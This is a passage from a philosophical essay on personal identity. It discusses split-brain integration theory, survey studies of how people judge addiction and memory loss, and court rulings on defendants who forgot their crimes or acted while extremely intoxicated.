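### What keeps two minds apart

The dispute over split brains is about the connections between the hemispheres. Nobody in it thinks that the number of minds depends on how clever each hemisphere is, which is a strong clue to what is wrong with the claim that higher functions distinguish one mind from another.

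Having a certain function can't be what makes Ann the mind she is, because the stranger and nearly every other adult can also reason, plan and reflect on themselves. The claim is more sensible if it means that Ann exists for as long as *her* capacity to reason lasts. But then one needs a way to tell her capacity from the stranger's, even if the two work in exactly the same way, and the obvious way is that they belong to different brains. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan explicitly includes the brain in his view. He holds that a person lasts as long as enough of the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, so the brain determines which mind it is, while the function determines only whether that mind still exists.

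A causal integration account explains why separate brains normally mean separate minds. What Ann sees affects her anger within a fraction of a second, her anger affects her voice, and she hears her voice and grows angrier. Nothing in Ann affects the stranger in this way. Sedatives or heavy drinking can weaken the links inside Ann's brain, but neither can link her brain to someone else's. So two people in a stupor are no closer to being one subject than two sober people are.

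The same account can apply to a divided brain. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi treats each hemisphere of a split-brain patient as a separate network that supports its own experience. The two also form a larger but much more weakly integrated network through inputs they share from below the cortex. In later versions of the theory, only the most integrated of several overlapping networks is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a whole brain scores 50 for integration and each hemisphere alone would score 20. As a surgeon gradually numbs the corpus callosum, the whole brain's score falls, but there is still one subject until it drops below 20, when there are suddenly two.

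The sudden jump is hard to accept because the patient's behaviour needn't change at that moment. One could keep the idea of integration and drop the rule that only the highest score counts. For some patients, there would then be no definite answer to whether there are one or two subjects, as Nagel suspected.

The opposite case also occurs naturally. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links one girl's thalamus to the other's. Their family says that one twin can sometimes tell what the other is looking at while her own eyes are covered. Lane mentions twins of this kind as a reason to doubt that a person's experiences are always hers alone. If the reports are right, two brains can share some experiences. The girls nevertheless have different tastes and argue with each other, and people who know them regard them as two people.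 Whatever they share depends on the tissue connecting their brains, and two strangers with identical thoughts have no such connection.

Integration is less useful for deciding whether someone is the same person from one day to the next. A deep anaesthetic would interrupt it, which raises the bridge problem again, and the natural answer is that the same brain supports the process before and after. Universalists would accept every fact about the links but deny that a gap between brains separates subjects. For anyone who thinks it does, a working brain seems to be needed both to make Ann a different subject from the stranger and to keep her the same person through the night. Ann had a working brain at 1 am, even if it was storing memories of the evening badly.

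## How survey participants and courts judge the drunk and the forgetful

The next day, Ann's friends decide whether she is the woman who shouted and whether to blame her, without examining her brain or counting her memories. If she had hurt someone, a court might have to decide too. Psychologists have asked members of the public about similar cases, and judges have ruled on real ones.

Philosophers usually test a theory of identity against their own reactions to invented cases, as Williams did with the torturer, and assume that other people would react the same way. Surveys can test this assumption, and *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews attempts to do so.

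### Memory, morals and the "same person"

In 2005 Sergey Blok and two colleagues told participants about a patient called Jim, whose doctors move his brain into a new body and destroy the old one. Participants agreed that the patient who woke up was Jim if his memories survived the operation, but disagreed with that claim if they didn't. Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno got the same result in 2010, so ordinary people seemed to side with Locke.

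In five experiments published in 2014, Nichols and Nina Strohminger then asked how far someone would still be the same person after losing one trait and keeping the others. In one story, Jim remembers nothing from before an accident but thinks and acts as he always did. Participants thought losing honesty or empathy changed who someone was more than losing memories, preferences or desires did.

A year later Nichols and Strohminger questioned the families of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which weakens the muscles, Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory, or frontotemporal dementia, which can damage moral conduct. Relatives of those with frontotemporal dementia were the most inclined to see the patient as a different person, and moral changes also did the most harm to family relationships. These answers deserve more weight than answers about Jim, because the relatives were describing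 people they knew. But the three diseases differ in many ways, so comparing them isolates the effect of moral change only roughly.

### Addiction and the "true self"

The surveys closest to Ann's case concern drugs. Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019), in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, ran six online studies with 3,620 Americans. In the first, 235 people read about another Jim, a 27-year-old. Some read that he had become addicted to drugs about a year earlier, and the others that he had recovered from an addiction. They answered four questions about how much he had changed as a person, on scales from 0 (for example, "exactly the same person as before") to 100 ("completely different person").

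The newly addicted Jim scored 74 on average and the recovered Jim 65, a modest gap of 0.45 standard deviations. In the second study the two scores were almost equal. When the researchers repeated the first study with 329 people, the gap shrank to 0.19 standard deviations, small enough that chance could explain it. Still, both Jims always scored closer to "completely different" than to "exactly the same".

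The researchers suspected that participants were reacting to a decline in Jim's morals, so they wrote stories about moral decline. In the fourth study, 1,178 people each read about one of five characters, including a science teacher and a truck driver, who became better or worse after starting or stopping a drug. Participants also rated how far the character had moved from their "true self".

| What happens in the story | Changed as a person (0–100) | Distance from true self (0–100) |
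|---|---|---|
| Starts a medicine and becomes a better person | 64 | 38 |
| Stops a medicine and becomes a worse person | 73 | 64 |
| Starts a recreational drug and becomes a worse person | 77 | 81 |
| Stops a recreational drug and becomes a better person | 68 | 27 |

With either kind of drug, a change for the worse added about nine points to the rating of how different the character seemed. Whether the character got better or worse accounted for only about 5% of the variation in those ratings, but about 40% of the variation in ratings of the true self. Characters who improved also scored well above the midpoint, so most of the difference rating seems to reflect how big the change was, and moral decline raises it somewhat. This supports a weaker claim than Earp and colleagues' conclusion that people see an addict as a different person mainly because they think his morals have declined.

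Even that had exceptions. In the fifth study, Jim scored about 75 after taking a medicine, whether it made him better or worse. The sixth tested the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a person's real self depends on which of his desires he wants to have. Before the drug changed him, Jim had wanted to be either a "bad boy" or "good old Jim". When he got the character he wanted, participants rated bad and good changes about the same, at 75 and 76, but when he didn't, they rated the bad change 83 and the good one 77.

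None of these studies was about being drunk. Earp and colleagues leave open whether people would judge an addiction to alcohol differently, and there seems to be no published survey about a single drunken evening or a blackout. The existing results suggest that Ann's friends would care less about her missing hours than about how she behaved during them. Observers of the drinkers whom Winograd and colleagues recorded reliably noticed only more extraversion, so if Ann is like those drinkers, her friends would have little moral decline to react to. Researchers could easily test this by giving people two stories about the same quarrel, one in which Ann remembers it and one in which she doesn't.

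### Changed or replaced?

Earp and colleagues quote a mother who wrote in a memoir about her son's addiction that he "was not the same person anymore". She still called him her son. In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that people in these studies are speaking in the same way, and mean that Jim has changed a great deal, not that someone else has taken his place. If Jim loses his conscience in an accident, nobody thinks that his debts are cancelled or that he needs a new passport. Someone who tickled Jim as a baby and again as an adult has tickled one person twice, however much he has changed.

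The questions in the addiction studies support this criticism. Participants said how much they agreed that Jim is "now pretty different from what he used to be all about", which makes sense only if he is still Jim. They also thought that recovered addicts had changed a lot and were close to their true selves. If "a different person" meant that a newcomer now had Jim's body, it would be odd to say that the newcomer was close to being the real Jim.

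Earp and colleagues largely accept the point. They say they meant to measure a deeper sense of "the same person", which they compare to the word "scientist". A woman with a science degree who runs experiments is a scientist, but if she ignores evidence, people may say she isn't a *true* scientist. Similarly, addicted Jim could be Jim in the technical sense but not who he really is. This explains how people can say both things without contradicting themselves, but it also means the ratings don't measure numerical identity.

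Others think the remark can be literal. Earp and colleagues cite a reply to Starmans and Bloom that gives moral traits a central role in identity. They also cite Christian Mott's suggestion that time limits on prosecution may partly reflect a feeling that after many years the offender is no longer fully the person who committed the crime. But such limits have simpler reasons, since witnesses forget and evidence disappears.

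Lithuanian separates the two senses of "same", with *tas pats* for one and the same thing and *toks pats* for something of the same kind. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika made the difference explicit to Lithuanian participants in 2016, the participants became more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. This weakens the earlier evidence that the public agrees with Locke, because some of the people who said that Jim without his memories wasn't the same person may have meant only that he was very unlike his old self.

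Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) took another approach in *The moral self and moral duties*. They reasoned that people have special duties to their mothers because of who their mothers are, and that these duties remain if a mother merely changes. So if participants think a changed person is owed less, they must be thinking at least partly about identity, not only about likeness.

The researchers asked 290 Americans to think of someone close to them, the "partner". In the story, a mad scientist swaps the partner's brain with a stranger's. Afterwards the patient with the partner's brain has either the partner's whole mind, no memories or no conscience. Participants said which patient, if either, was their partner. They then learned that both patients would die without an injection and that there was only one dose. In a second study, 288 people read the same story but had to decide which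 patient, if either, to take home and nurse. The table gives the percentages who chose the patient with the partner's brain.

| What happened to the mind | "Is my partner", study 1 | Would save, study 1 | "Is my partner", study 2 | Would care for, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 81% | 65% | 76% |
| Lost all memories | 63% | 86% | 60% | 61% |
| Lost conscience | 51% | 67% | 59% | 63% |

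In the first study, participants were less willing both to identify and to save a patient without a conscience. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people were tracking identity as well as similarity. But the effect on identification disappeared in the second study. Answers also varied between the studies when the story was the same, as in the first row, where the share who recognised their partner fell from 76% to 65%.

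Inferring identity from duties is doubtful too. In the first study, 86% would have saved the patient with no memories, though only 63% thought this patient was their partner. So at least a fifth of that group would have saved someone they didn't think was their partner. People can also feel they owe less to someone who is still the same person. The patient without a conscience feels nothing when the scientist threatens to torture the people he used to love, and 23% of participants would have let both patients die rather than save him. They may have thought him dangerous, or no longer deserving, without thinking he was somebody else.

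When Everett and colleagues asked participants which of two patients was their partner, no more than 10% of any group chose the one with the partner's body, although about one in three answered "neither" after complete amnesia. Most people chose the patient with the partner's brain even when it had lost every memory, whereas Blok's participants denied that a patient in that state was Jim. But Blok asked a different question, which was only whether the survivor was Jim, and didn't offer a second patient to choose. Williams's readers also judged differently depending on how he told his story, identifying the person with the mind in one version and with the body in the other.

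Even a survey with a clear question would measure only what people believe. How much that matters depends on the theory of identity. If Parfit is right that in some cases the only question left is which words to use, then how people use the words is a large part of the answer. For an animalist, a majority who thought Ann had been replaced at 11 pm would simply be mistaken, as a majority who thought whales were fish would be.

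### Trying people who cannot remember

If Ann had hit her friend with a bottle and killed him, she would face a homicide charge while knowing only what other people had told her about the killing.

In 1959, Guenter Podola was accused in England of murdering a police officer. His lawyers said the court could not try him because he had forgotten the whole period of the killing and his arrest. B. J. Brown (1960), in *R. v. Podola*, notes that nobody in England was known to have used memory loss in this way before. Podola's counsel compared his mind to a railway engine that had shed a carriage and kept going. After nine days on these preliminary issues, the jury found that the amnesia was not genuine. The trial went ahead, and the judge sentenced Podola to death.

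The Court of Criminal Appeal then ruled that Podola, who was later hanged, would have been fit for trial even if the jury had believed that he had lost his memory. A genuine loss of memory "did not of itself render the appellant insane" (here meaning unfit for trial), according to a passage quoted in the case summary *Regina v Podola*. Under a test that dates from 1836, a defendant must be able to plead, to know that he may object to a juror and to follow the evidence. Someone can do all this without remembering the crime.

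The prosecution had warned that otherwise every drunk who couldn't remember the night before, and every motorist with concussion, would be unfit for trial. Brown replies that few people would try this, because the courts could detain anyone they found unfit, possibly for life. He also thinks a defendant may have forgotten a good defence, such as that he drank gin in the honest belief that it was lemonade. Brown argues that such a defendant can follow his trial only as a spectator does.

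This is a serious objection even if nobody doubts who did the killing. Ann's friend might have attacked her first, when nobody else was in the room. Ann would then have lost the best evidence in her favour, her memory of the attack, but she would still be the woman who swung the bottle. Memory matters at a trial because it is evidence, so a court could decide that trying her was unfair without accepting Locke's view of what a person is.

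The ruling also fits badly with Locke's explanation that courts punish the drunkard because he can't prove that he has forgotten. The appeal judges assumed that the forgetting was real and still saw no obstacle to a trial. Locke could answer that they were wrong, but not that their practice rests only on doubts about whether the forgetting is real.

English courts have kept to the rule. LCCSA's *R v M* (2003), a note on the website of a London solicitors' association, describes a man whose lawyers said he had anterograde amnesia and couldn't follow the proceedings. The jury found him fit for trial, and the appeal judges upheld the finding. The Court of Appeal's *Moyle v R* (2008) repeats the Podola test for a man with paranoid schizophrenia. In 2016 the Law Commission's *A modern approach to unfitness to plead* proposed asking instead whether defendants can make decisions and take part effectively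 in the trial. That test might help someone who forgets each witness by the time the next one speaks. It is less clear that it would help Ann, who could follow everything in court and would lack only her own account of the night.

### Punishing people who cannot remember

American judges have considered whether a state may execute a prisoner who has forgotten his crime. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985, and an Alabama court sentenced him to death. Some thirty years later he had several strokes, and doctors diagnosed vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing.

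The US Supreme Court had already held that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments prevents a state from executing someone whose mental illness keeps them from having a "rational understanding" of why it wants to. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that losing the memory of a crime does not by itself rule out execution. She pointed out that you don't remember the American Civil War but can still understand it. If your mother told you that your school had sent you home on your first day for hitting a classmate, you would understand that too. In the same way, someone who "blacked out a crime" and later learned of it could understand why the state wanted to punish him.

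Three of the eight justices who took part dissented, objecting that Madison's lawyers had changed their argument after the Court agreed to hear the case. By then the lawyers had conceded that memory loss alone was not enough to bar his execution, and no justice argued that it was.

Memory loss can still help make a prisoner unfit for execution when it combines with other mental problems. Kagan's examples are a prisoner who can't keep new memories, so he soon forgets what people tell him about his crime and punishment, and one who can't take in the information at all. She also held that dementia can make someone unfit for execution, just as delusions can. The Court sent the case back because the Alabama judge might have thought that only delusions counted. It gave no opinion on whether Madison understood why he was to be executed.

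This approach would treat Ann and K.C. differently. Ann needs to be told only once what she did. K.C., who was shocked again each time he heard about the attacks of 11 September, might have had to learn every day why he was in prison. So the ability to form new memories matters more to the Court than the memory of the crime.

A follower of Locke could use the Civil War example against the Court. You understand the war without remembering it, but you didn't fight in it, and nobody could fairly punish you for it. So understanding why somebody deserves punishment doesn't show that you are the one who deserves it. The Court didn't need to show this, because a jury had already convicted Madison and nobody disputed that he was the killer. The Court takes his identity for granted, as the phrase "a crime you committed" shows, and asks whether punishing him now would serve any purpose. When Kagan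 writes that "Moral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment," she therefore directly rejects Locke's view of desert, but she gives no rival account of what makes someone the same person.

### Drinking oneself out of control

Forgetting a crime does not excuse it, but having had no control over one's body at the time usually does. Lawyers call this lack of control automatism, and in 1994 the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether a man could plead it if drinking had caused it.

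Henri Daviault had drunk seven or eight beers and then most of a bottle of brandy before he sexually assaulted a woman. He said he remembered nothing between his first glass of brandy and waking up in her bed. A pharmacologist testified that someone with so much alcohol in his blood may lose contact with reality and be unaware of what he is doing, and would probably not remember it. The judges ruled that he could use extreme intoxication as a defence. After a public outcry, Canada's Parliament added section 33.1 to the criminal code to rule out this defence for violent offences. The bill's preamble mentioned the close association between violence and intoxication, and the harm to women and children in particular.

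Under a section of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2003), an accused person who had made himself intoxicated could not plead that he lacked the intention or control that the offence normally requires. The section required him to have fallen well below a reasonable standard of care, but it treated the violence itself as proof that he had, however cautiously he had drunk. Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, gives the example of a man who smoked marijuana to help him sleep, fell into a state like automatism and attacked his roommate.

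In May 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously struck the section down, in rulings on three men who had taken drugs and lost touch with reality. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2022), one of them, Matthew Brown, consumed alcohol and "magic mushrooms" at a party in Calgary, broke into a nearby house and attacked a woman, who suffered permanent injuries. The judges restored his acquittal. They objected that the section allowed a court to convict someone who had neither meant to do anything violent nor been in control when he did it.

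Parliament replaced the section within six weeks. Under the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2022), someone in a state of extreme intoxication still commits the offence if he was seriously careless about what he consumed. The court must consider whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that the substance might cause such a state and lead him to harm somebody.

Tiffany, a philosopher at Simon Fraser University in Canada, thinks the new Section 33.1 is fairer but still wrong. Criminal lawyers generally hold that a guilty mind must accompany a guilty act. Picking up a book is not a crime, but picking it up to steal it is, so the intention is part of what the person does. Tiffany thinks Section 33.1 convicts people of something they never did, because it takes the fault from the evening's drinking and attaches it to the violence that came later.

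Tiffany compares two men who take a drug that weakens their self-control, one in order to commit a sexual assault and the other merely careless about the risk. If both then commit an assault, they are equally guilty under the reasoning behind section 33.1, although only the first intended it. He would replace the section with a new offence of dangerous intoxication. The wrong would be getting into that state, and any violence would be a consequence of it, as a fatal crash is a consequence of deciding to drive drunk. This is close to Molyneux's view that the drunkard's fault lies in his drinking, though Molyneux would also have punished him for a killing committed while drunk.

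Under the proposal, a court could hold Matthew Brown responsible only for taking an illegal drug, because the trial judge found that nobody could have foreseen his reaction. Whether it could convict Daviault for the harm would depend on factors such as whether he had been violent before. Tiffany says he isn't entirely comfortable with this, but he points out that the rewritten section also requires a foreseeable risk.

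Losing control also makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. Cindy Talock drank three cups of vodka punch at a party without knowing that someone had added a drug. She lost control and tried to drive home, and the police stopped her. Tiffany imagines two other endings, in which Talock passes out or kills someone on the road. She could not have chosen between them, because she had already lost control. Philosophers disagree about whether people are more to blame when things they can't control turn out badly. Tiffany argues that anyone who thinks bad luck doesn't add to blame should also think that what a person does as an automaton doesn't add to it.

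The dispute is only about when Daviault was at fault. Parliament and Tiffany both assume that the man who drank the brandy was the man who committed the assault, since otherwise there would be no reason to blame one for what the other drank. Nobody had to say what made him the same man, and Canadian law would be the same whether it was his body, his brain or his character.

A blackout is much easier to prove than automatism, and courts could confuse them. Daviault's memory gap may have seemed to support the claim that he was unaware of what he was doing, and the pharmacologist's evidence linked the two. But Goodwin's men described films, did sums and named their old teachers during hours they later forgot. A drinker's honest report that he remembers nothing is therefore weak evidence that he had lost control. The Canadian judges also left in place the rule that intoxication short of automatism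 is no defence to violent crimes such as assault. If Ann had hit her friend, she could hardly have claimed automatism, because everyone at the party had just heard her tell him exactly how much he owed her.
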